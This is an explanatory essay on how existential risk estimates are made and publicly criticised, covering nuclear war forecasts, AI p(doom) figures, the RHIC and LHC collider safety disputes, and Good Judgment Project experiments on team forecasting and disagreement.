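# Norms for public critique of existential risk estimates

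## Existential risk estimates and why they need outside critics

An existential risk estimate is a stated probability that an event will kill all of humanity, or permanently ruin its prospects, within a given period. People publish such estimates for nuclear war, engineered disease, physics experiments and artificial intelligence (AI). The term also covers forecasts of smaller catastrophes, such as a nuclear exchange, that inform the larger estimate. For AI, the estimate is usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), no standard method exists for calculating it.

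In October 2022, during the eighth month of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two estimates of the risk of nuclear war appeared five days apart. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine at 1.6%. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, put the chance of an imminent major nuclear war between the United States and Russia at one in six, which the news site Futurism reported. His estimate, about 17%, was roughly ten times Samotsvety's.

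### What such a number means

Tegmark and Samotsvety both split the forecast into steps, estimated the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplied the results. Tegmark estimated a 30% chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, an 80% chance of a conventional NATO strike on Russia in response, and a 70% chance of escalation from there to all-out war, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168. Samotsvety estimated a 16.4% chance of nuclear use within a year and a 9.6% chance of it spreading beyond Ukraine within the following year, which gives 0.016.

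The two estimates are less than a factor of two apart on the chance of nuclear use in Ukraine, but almost a factor of six apart on what would happen next (56% against 9.6%). The crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a disputant's estimate, is therefore whether leaders could stop the escalation after a first detonation.

The two numbers also describe slightly different events. A single warhead on a Polish airfield would count toward Samotsvety's estimate but not Tegmark's, so the real gap is wider than tenfold. Tegmark's estimate also gives no date beyond "imminent". According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a lone extinction probability is informative when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. Critics can also misstate these details. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put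 the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later restated this as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over a decade would come to about 4% by the end of 2030, so the error more than doubles his estimate.

Most forecasters like to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Russia and NATO have never had a nuclear exchange, but forecasters can still estimate a rate from that record. In an earlier forecast from March 2022 (Samotsvety, 2022), group member Nuño Sempere used a rule that goes back to Laplace, which puts the chance of an event in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. He made two judgements in applying it. He counted from 1953, which gave 1/71, or 1.4% a year, and he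 then halved that figure because the rule tends to give estimates that are too high.

Groups must then pool their members' numbers. Samotsvety uses the geometric mean of odds, which means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds, taking the n-th root, and converting the result back to a probability. Two forecasters at 50% and 1% have odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 99. The square root of 1/99 is about 0.1, which is a probability of 9%. A plain average would give 25.5%. Few readers would notice the choice of rule, but it can change the answer by a factor of four. The seven people who forecast the spread beyond Ukraine in October gave answers from 1 in 100,000 to 40%. Dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the other five's odds gives the 9.6% above. Using the same method on all seven gives 3.5%, and a plain average of all seven gives 14.5%.

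### Who acts on it

Some readers want to know whether to leave town. In March, Samotsvety considered this question for London and estimated the risk over the coming month at 24 micromorts, or a 24-in-a-million chance of death. For someone with 50 years left to live, that risk reduces life expectancy by about ten hours. The group did not recommend evacuating. In October, it advised leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

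Others use risk estimates to choose what to work on. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes how Jacob Tsimerman announced, straight after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. To explain such a move, Gowers calculates that if mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. A funder can use the same method to calculate that a project that cuts the extinction risk from AI by a tenth would save about 80 million expected lives if the risk is 10%, but 8 million if it is 1%. A tenfold error in the risk estimate therefore causes a tenfold error in the apparent value of the grant.

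These estimates also reach governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites estimates of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as grounds for action. Both estimates are for catastrophe, a broader category than extinction. By October 2026, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) was calling the term "suddenly mainstream".

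### Why events do not correct it

Weather forecasters get corrected every day by a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The best known is the Brier score, which is the squared error, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Over a few hundred days, bad forecasters get noticeably higher scores.

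Extinction forecasts can't be scored like forecasts of repeated events, because extinction happens at most once and would leave nobody to do the scoring. If a decade passes without it, someone who said 1% and someone who said 10% can both claim to have been reasonable. In *Ukraine Post #8*, the blogger thezvi called scoring rules and wagers "essentially useless" for nuclear war for these reasons, arguing that forecasters can look back and ask whether their reasoning was good, but that "I was right" means nothing. Many of the estimates also run to 2050 or 2100, far too late for anyone to use the lesson.

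A good forecasting record on short-term questions only partly helps in judging who can estimate existential risk well. Superforecasters, generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments, earned those records on questions that resolved soon. Domain experts may have no forecasting record at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds no empirical basis for weighting forecasting skill against subject expertise when predicting the arrival of human-level AI. It also warns that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not transfer to long-term, vaguely defined ones.

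Plentiful data on smaller disasters do not settle the matter either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal used a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical curve, and extended the curve to the whole human race. The result was a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the trend holds over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more, where a slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

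### The case for challenging it in public

If events will not find the errors, people have to. The reason to expect errors is general, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote it as a formula. In simpler symbols than theirs, let r be the risk that a report states, f the chance that the report's argument is flawed, and q the chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk that a reader should believe in is then

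$$(1 - f)\,r + f\,q$$

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same small chance of a flaw would barely change an estimate of 10%. But the arguments behind p(doom) estimates are hardly 99.9% certain to be sound, and allowing for a flaw can lower those estimates. If the argument for a 10% estimate has an even chance of failing, and the risk is 1% if it fails, the overall risk is 5.5%.

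Authors are badly placed to find flaws in their own work, and they tend to ask for comments from people who think as they do. Ord and colleagues recount that the RHIC, an American particle collider, ran for five years on a safety argument with a gap before Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, neither of whom had written the safety report, noticed it. Publishing an estimate with its reasoning lets outsiders check the argument without being asked.

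Private review, which Samotsvety commissioned in March 2022, can also catch errors, but readers cannot see which objections were raised or how the author answered them. By October, Samotsvety was publishing its forecasters' reasons alongside their probabilities, in response to earlier feedback, and linking to its track record. A note on the post disclosed an aggregation error, corrected the day after publication, and linked to the old version. Together, these disclosures give readers a fair idea of how much to rely on the 1.6% estimate.

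Public challenge also exposes copied estimates. Deference means adopting an estimate because of who made it, without checking the argument, so it increases the number of estimates without adding evidence. titotal sketches how a prominent thinker's offhand 5% could become a community's moderate position, though an offhand 0.1% could have done so just as easily. Pooling estimates makes this worse. If five forecasters copy the 5% and a sixth works out 0.1% alone, the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 2.6%. Counting the five copies as one estimate lowers it to 0.7%.

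Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put one survey question on AI risk to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers on the same question. Models released later agreed more closely but did not give higher estimates. Because 18% of the explanations referred to sources such as surveys, experts and forecasters, Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements and warns that the models may convey a consensus that humans do not have. Asking several chatbots may therefore give little more information than one opinion poll.

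### What it costs

Criticism takes time, most of it the critic's. *Nuclear War*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, lists Tegmark's post as a four-minute read with 169 comments. A bounty, a payment to anyone who finds an error in a published work, shifts some of the burden to the author. Adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under agreed procedures to locate or test their disagreement, also does this in a way, because both sides share the work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts in successive rounds, suggests adversarial collaboration for the disagreements that remained after the polling.

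Criticism can also mislead. When a critic refutes an argument for 10%, a hurried reader may wrongly conclude that the risk is 0% and relax. Criticism can also cause needless alarm, since a public fight draws attention to the estimate. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that AI researchers "shook the world" with their warning that September, and a headline of that sort will spread further than any later correction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, counts both undue scepticism and undue alarm as harms, and observes that online debate over AI risk has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as terms of abuse. People who expect that treatment may keep their estimates to themselves. It is hard to know how often this happens, because those estimates are never published, but the decisions that would have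 drawn on them still get made, using guesses that nobody can inspect.

These costs seem to me to argue for better manners and cheaper procedures more than for silence.

### Five things a critic can attack

Much confusion comes from answering an objection the critic didn't raise. The nuclear policy specialist J. Peter Scoblic raised three kinds of objection in a single post replying to Samotsvety's London forecast.

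- An input: Scoblic put the chance of a strike on London, once Russia and NATO had exchanged nuclear fire, at 65%, where Samotsvety had 18%.
- The structure of the model: he wanted the first step to be a conventional war, which has historical parallels, and not a nuclear exchange, which has none.
- The presentation: he argued that micromorts and lost hours sanitize the threat and may discourage policymakers from acting on it.
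- The author's record: Tegmark mentioned that he had predicted Russia's annexations the previous spring, and a reader asked for a link.
- The use of a number at all: *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that no validated model or method stands behind the figures.

Each kind of criticism calls for a different reply. New evidence can settle a dispute about an input, and an author can respond to an objection about a model by rebuilding it and checking whether the estimate changes. A complaint about presentation may be fair without changing the probability, though presentation affects what people estimate as well as how they react. In one survey that titotal cites, the public's median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. A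 poor track record is a reason to discount an estimate, but it does not show which step is wrong. Revising an estimate from 10% to 3% does not address the objection that neither figure means anything.

In any of these disputes, whether the criticism was right is a separate question from whether it was made and answered well. A good critic states the claim accurately, addresses the argument and shows the working, and a good author replies to the point and changes what needs changing. Shendruk got Hubinger's date wrong, which is a fault of conduct, but her complaint that no data support his 10% has to be judged separately. Scoblic sent his forecast to Samotsvety before posting so that the group could check it for major errors, which was good conduct but has no bearing on whether 65% is a better number than 18%.

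## Particle colliders: physicists' safety bounds and their critics, 1999 to 2010

In July 1999 the *Sunday Times* reported that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, might destroy the Earth. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), RHIC collides gold nuclei sent in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring, to recreate the instant after the Big Bang. Brookhaven replied in a press release that there was "no chance" of a disaster, as Physics World reported in *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999).

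Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, commissioned four physicists to compile the safety arguments in one report. One of them, Frank Wilczek, may have caused the alarm earlier when he replied to a reader's letter in *Scientific American* and compared a possible product of the collisions to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary matter. If a strangelet were stable, had a negative charge and came to rest, it would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and repeat this until it had consumed the planet. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues thought each of these conditions was unlikely. Using one model of particle production, they estimated about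 one dangerous strangelet per 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its ten planned years.

### The argument from the Moon

Physicists cannot calculate the properties of strange matter reliably, so the panel also looked for evidence in nature. Their argument goes as follows.

1. Cosmic rays include iron nuclei, and the Moon has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Over five billion years about 10²⁸ iron nuclei have struck iron there at the energies of the AGS, an older Brookhaven accelerator.
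2. If each collision has a chance p of making a dangerous strangelet, the Moon has produced 10²⁸ × p of them.
3. Most would break up. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so the debris flies on and smashes into other nuclei, whereas RHIC's beams meet head-on and can leave debris almost stationary. The panel allowed a factor of a million for this, which leaves 10²² × p.
4. The Moon has not turned into strange matter, so 10²² × p cannot be much more than 1, and p cannot be much more than 10⁻²².
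5. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a risk below 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 50 billion, over the life of the machine.

The result depends heavily on the first step. The panel thought that iron was nearly as good as gold for making strangelets, and that lower energies were better than RHIC's. Counting only collisions at RHIC's energy weakens the bound to 1 in 100,000. Very energetic gold nuclei are so rare in cosmic rays that also requiring gold, which RHIC uses, raises the bound to 1, which excludes nothing.

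Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, were more worried about step 3. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that if collisions produce strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding pair, practically none made on the Moon would survive. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in the gas that later forms stars, about 10¹⁶ × p of them per star, and each would eventually convert its star in something like a supernova. A galaxy has only about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed a rate 50% higher. So p must be below 10⁻¹⁹, and the ten-year risk below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. They concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

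They were more careful about ALICE, a heavy-ion experiment planned for CERN's own Large Hadron Collider (LHC). At ALICE's higher energy, their safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller. That works out to an upper bound on the risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and they advised looking for better limits.

### Kent's multiplication

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, mostly left the astrophysics alone and asked whether these bounds were small enough. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound from supernovae by a world population of six billion:

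$$2 \times 10^{-8} \times 6 \times 10^{9} = 120$$

He argued that, by the usual principles of risk analysis, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. He thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill that many. Multiplying the other bounds by the world's population gives very different expected death tolls.

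| Evidence and assumption | Upper bound on the ten-year risk | Upper bound on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron at AGS energy (Jaffe and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon, gold at AGS energy (Jaffe and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron at RHIC energy (Jaffe and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold at RHIC energy (Jaffe and colleagues) | 1 | everyone |

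These figures are upper bounds on the risk rather than estimates of it. Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero, and is zero if current theory is right. But both groups had at first presented the bounds as sufficient reassurance on their own, and a bound is sufficient only if a risk that high would be acceptable.

Some of the reassurance was wrong. Even if the risk is at most 1 in 500 million a year, the Earth's destruction over 500 million years could still be more likely than not. In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues described bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed how they had made this mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon should have collected about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its survival would be almost impossible. But if the chance at RHIC is 1 in 10,000,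 the expected number on the Moon is one, and the Moon survives with probability e⁻¹, or 37%. Its survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance.

Neither group had compared its bound with any standard of acceptable risk, and Kent could find no serious attempt to set one for catastrophes. He borrowed one from British rules on nuclear waste, which allow about a one-in-a-million annual chance of an accident that might kill five people. Scaling this to the world's population gives a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²². He also reported that people involved in policy at both laboratories had discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial extinction risk smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders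 a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

The multiplication is hard to fault, but the threshold is more debatable because it ignores the experiment's value. Kent conceded that a cost-benefit case for RHIC might succeed, but said that its defenders had not made one. They had instead called the risk negligible.

### How the authors and the laboratory responded

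Jaffe and colleagues withdrew their comments on the bounds after Kent criticised them. In their revised report, they declined to say what risk is acceptable, rested the case for safety on theory, and thanked Kent for correspondence. They also conceded that the argument from supernovae has a gap, because strangelets might last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay in space before any star forms. They thanked both Kent and W. L. Wagner, who wrote the letter to *Scientific American*, for help with this point. This gap and the one in step 3 left them with no fully satisfactory limit from observation alone. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent acknowledged that such gaps do not affect the theoretical arguments.

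De Rújula was less helpful, telling *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. If he meant that an upper bound is not an estimate, he was right, but his own paper had used the bound to declare the experiment safe.

Brookhaven handled the correction worst. According to Kent, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version. He knew of no effort to seek authorisation again or to tell the press that the safety case had changed. A correction should reach the people who made the decision as well as specialists.

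Kent's own conduct was mixed. He wrote to Dar and colleagues about their misstatements in January 2000, years before his critique came out, but the critique is sarcastic in places. It also gave the panel's weakest usable bound as twice its true value. Kent corrected the figure in 2015, after a reader, Eric Johnson, queried it, and explained that the error made no material difference.

### Survivors and their evidence

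RHIC's critics had also raised vacuum decay, the possibility that empty space is not in its most stable state and that a violent enough collision could tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Jaffe and colleagues answered with a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us. None of them destroyed us, which for iron nuclei gave an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability of vacuum decay.

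Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that our survival cannot show that vacuum decays are rare, because nobody can observe one and live. Even if they sterilised a typical region every 10,000 years, the few observers left would still look back on an unbroken past, as we do.

They repaired the argument in two ways. Strangelets and black holes could have destroyed other planets or stars and left us alive to notice, so the survival of those bodies is evidence that such disasters are rare. For vacuum decay they needed different evidence, and used the Earth's late formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that had formed early. From data on planet formation they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that the average time between catastrophes exceeds 1.1 billion years, which makes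 the natural risk at most about 10⁻⁹ a year. The Brookhaven report had claimed that natural events trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would, so they concluded that the risk from accelerators is at most about 10⁻¹² a year.

Kent objected to the repair in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He argued that a planet's formation date gives no evidence about a hazard that strikes only existing planets, because early and late planets have the same chance of lasting any given time. He is right about strangelets and asteroids. His objection has little force for vacuum decay, which would destroy the gas before a planet formed as thoroughly as the planet afterwards. Vacuum decay sets the numerical limit in the extended version of December 2005, which thanks Kent, among others, for finding loopholes in the first version.

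His other two objections are more serious. One is that the Brookhaven report, on conservative assumptions, supports a ratio of only 10, not 1,000, which would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰. The other is that Tegmark and Bostrom called 10⁻¹² "reassuringly small", although it is a thousand times the level Kent had derived from radiation policy.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

By 2008 critics had found mistakes in the original reports and disputed the repair. The formula that Ord and colleagues published that year allows for mistakes that nobody has found yet, and it follows from the basic rules of probability. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, and never both, so

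$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A)$$

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

This is the formula given earlier, with P(X | A) for the stated risk r, P(not A) for f and P(X | not A) for q. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their bound, by Ord and colleagues' count. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Now suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1 in 1,000. Then

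$$P(X) \approx 2 \times 10^{-8} \times 0.997 + 0.001 \times 0.003 \approx 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

That is 150 times the stated bound, and it raises Kent's 120 expected deaths to about 18,000. Nearly all of the total comes from the second term, which is larger than the first unless the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is below about 1 in 150,000.

The dispute therefore depends on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger. If the argument from supernovae fails, the theoretical reasons for doubting strangelets remain, and a physicist who trusts them can put this probability far below 1 in 150,000. But theoretical arguments can also fail, through what Ord and colleagues classify as errors of theory, model or calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test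 understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. As a rough guide to how often serious flaws occur, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. They allow that the rate may be lower in physics.

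The formula also makes Kent's standard very hard to meet. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, it can establish a risk below 10⁻¹⁵ only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is below 10⁻¹². No single argument will meet the standard, but several independent ones might, because all of them would have to fail at once.

### The LHC and the case of the stable black hole

In some theories with extra dimensions of space, CERN's Large Hadron Collider could make microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected these to evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, but critics asked what would happen if they did not. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) explained why evaporation is very likely, then assumed that the black holes do not evaporate.

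Many of the black holes would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made the same objects, and the charge would have stopped them inside the Earth and the Sun, both of which have survived. This argument doesn't cover black holes that are both neutral and stable, an odd combination because the process that would neutralise a black hole follows from the same quantum principles as evaporation. Giddings and Mangano assumed such black holes anyway and calculated how fast they would grow, which depends on the distance below which extra dimensions change the strength of gravity. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would need longer than the lifetime of the solar system to consume the planet. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would already have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars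 that astronomers know to be a billion years old or more. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments rules out the danger at every distance. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they took the worst case by assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

This is the best reply to criticism in the dispute, because it assumes the critics' premise is true and works out what would follow. CERN's official review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), appeared in the same month. It updated a 2003 study and could draw on results from RHIC, where collisions had matched simple thermal models in which strangelets are unlikely to form. Kent had asked for experts with no stake in the experiments, but four of the review's five authors worked at CERN, including Mangano.

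Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but did not think it settled the question. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is, must then stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. The safety case did not include an argument for a lower figure, though many physicists would find 0.15% absurdly high for an event with no known mechanism. Five years after Kent's critique, no one had settled how many expected deaths would be acceptable either.

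Giddings and Mangano gave no probability and concluded only that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds of a black hole disaster at the LHC, though Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. A figure that small can only be P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument is dozens of orders of magnitude greater.

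### Opposed teams

The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero was concerned with how openly scientists discussed these risks. Kent cites his paper *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2000) for the warning that when reassurance looks like public relations, it damages the credibility of all scientists on questions of risk and leaves public debate worse informed. Brookhaven had given cause for such suspicion by announcing in July 1999 that there was "no chance" of disaster, before Marburger released his summary of the panel's findings in October.

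Calogero's remedy, as Ord and colleagues describe it, was to use two teams. A blue team of experts tries to assess the risk objectively, and a red team of devil's advocates tries to demonstrate that the danger is real. The teams criticise each other in repeated rounds, revising their models and estimates as they go. Marburger had instead asked his four physicists for a single report of the arguments about safety. This left the red team's work to whoever took an interest, and so the survivorship flaw came to light late. Commissioning critics in advance, as was later done for the paid reviews of Joseph Carlsmith's AI risk report, makes the timing of scrutiny depend less on luck.

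Later safety studies began at an earlier stage of a collider's development. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, analysed stable black holes for a machine that was still only proposed, using white dwarfs and neutron stars as Giddings and Mangano had. A red team could check such an analysis for errors, but it would have no special authority to decide what chance of destroying the Earth is acceptable.

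## Written rules for disagreement in forecasting teams and online forums

Calogero proposed a blue team and a red team but did not specify how they should argue. The best experimental evidence on how to argue comes from forecasts of ordinary world events. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict political and economic events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, produced the best forecasts in the first two years. It also ran experiments within the tournament and gave some of its volunteers advice on how to disagree.

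### Teams against people working alone

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on those two years. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine combinations of training and working arrangement. Volunteers took a 45-minute course in probability, a course in imagining scenarios, or no course. They then forecast alone, alone but able to see the spread of other people's forecasts, or in online teams of up to 25. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and volunteers could revise their answers until the question closed.

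The project used a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for both answers, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 on yes-or-no questions. These were the average scores in the first year, leaving out the scenario course:

| Way of working | Course | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | none | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
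| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | none | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In a team | none | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Alone | probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In a team | probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Teams without the course had almost no advantage over people working alone in the first week, but by the last week their average error was 29% lower. Seeing other people's numbers without discussing them did little for volunteers who had not taken the course, but it accounts for more than half of the final gap between working alone and working in a team (0.06 of 0.10) for those who had. The share of the teams' advantage in the table that can be attributed to discussion therefore depends on whether volunteers had taken the course. Because volunteers chose which questions to answer, the researchers standardised the scores within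 each question, and teams still came out ahead.

A fairer test for a team is whether it beats the pooled forecast of many people working separately, since pooling alone cancels some individual errors. The margin is smaller on this test, about 10% for teams of ordinary forecasters according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

### What the teams were taught about arguing

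Groups can make people conform or split into factions. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that they designed their forecasting teams so that the benefits of sharing knowledge and holding each other to strict standards would outweigh these harms. They therefore gave every team guidance on demanding good evidence, explaining forecasts to others and offering constructive criticism.

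Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* lists three skills for handling disagreement. Perspective taking means understanding the other side's argument well enough to restate it to their satisfaction. Precision questioning means helping others clarify their arguments so nobody misunderstands them. Constructive confrontation means "learning to disagree without being disagreeable".

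An invented exchange on the Berlusconi question shows how the last two work. Anna posts 30% and writes that Berlusconi has survived confidence votes before. Ben, who is at 60%, asks whether her forecast covers a resignation as well as a lost vote, since the question counts both. Anna had considered only votes, and she moves to 45%. Ben explains that he is still higher because the earlier votes took place when Italy could borrow cheaply, and he asks what would change her mind. She names two allies whose defection would take her to 70%. Ben's first question resolved a disagreement about what the number meant, and his second identified a crux that both of them can watch for in the news.

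### How far the result carries

Random assignment makes it fairly safe to conclude that being in one of these teams improved forecasts, but not that the rules for disagreement did. Every team received the guidance, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of having teammates, reading the news articles they shared, and seeing a team score on a leader board.

Two other findings are weaker evidence for the rules than the main comparison. Team members who wrote more comments were more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.2, and keen forecasters probably comment more anyway. In the second year, the project put its 60 best performers, the original superforecasters, into five separate teams. They scored 0.07 in the last week of a question, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams. But the project had selected them for skill, and they also made 7.8 predictions per question, compared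 with 1.6 for ordinary teams.

The result is even harder to apply to existential risk. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, so bad habits of argument would soon lower a team's score. In *Superforecasting*, Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) expect training in judgement to help most on questions with some data and logic to work with. They see little advantage in it for problems that are "just too hard to crack", such as predicting when the next game-changing technology will appear. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive looks much like their example.

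A single outcome reveals little about the quality of a forecast. One question from the first year asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near the base rate of 20% and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams that had taken a course averaged 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have produced those scores. The teams' forecasts may well have been better founded despite the worse score.

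### Assigned and sincere dissent

Calogero's devil's advocates would argue that the danger was real whether or not they believed it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has spent years testing whether such assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent.

In one of her experiments, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant discussed a compensation case with people whose contributions the experimenters had written in advance. On the first ballot, two of these people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. A third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high sum. Some participants learned that B sincerely favored the high sum, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both versions. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

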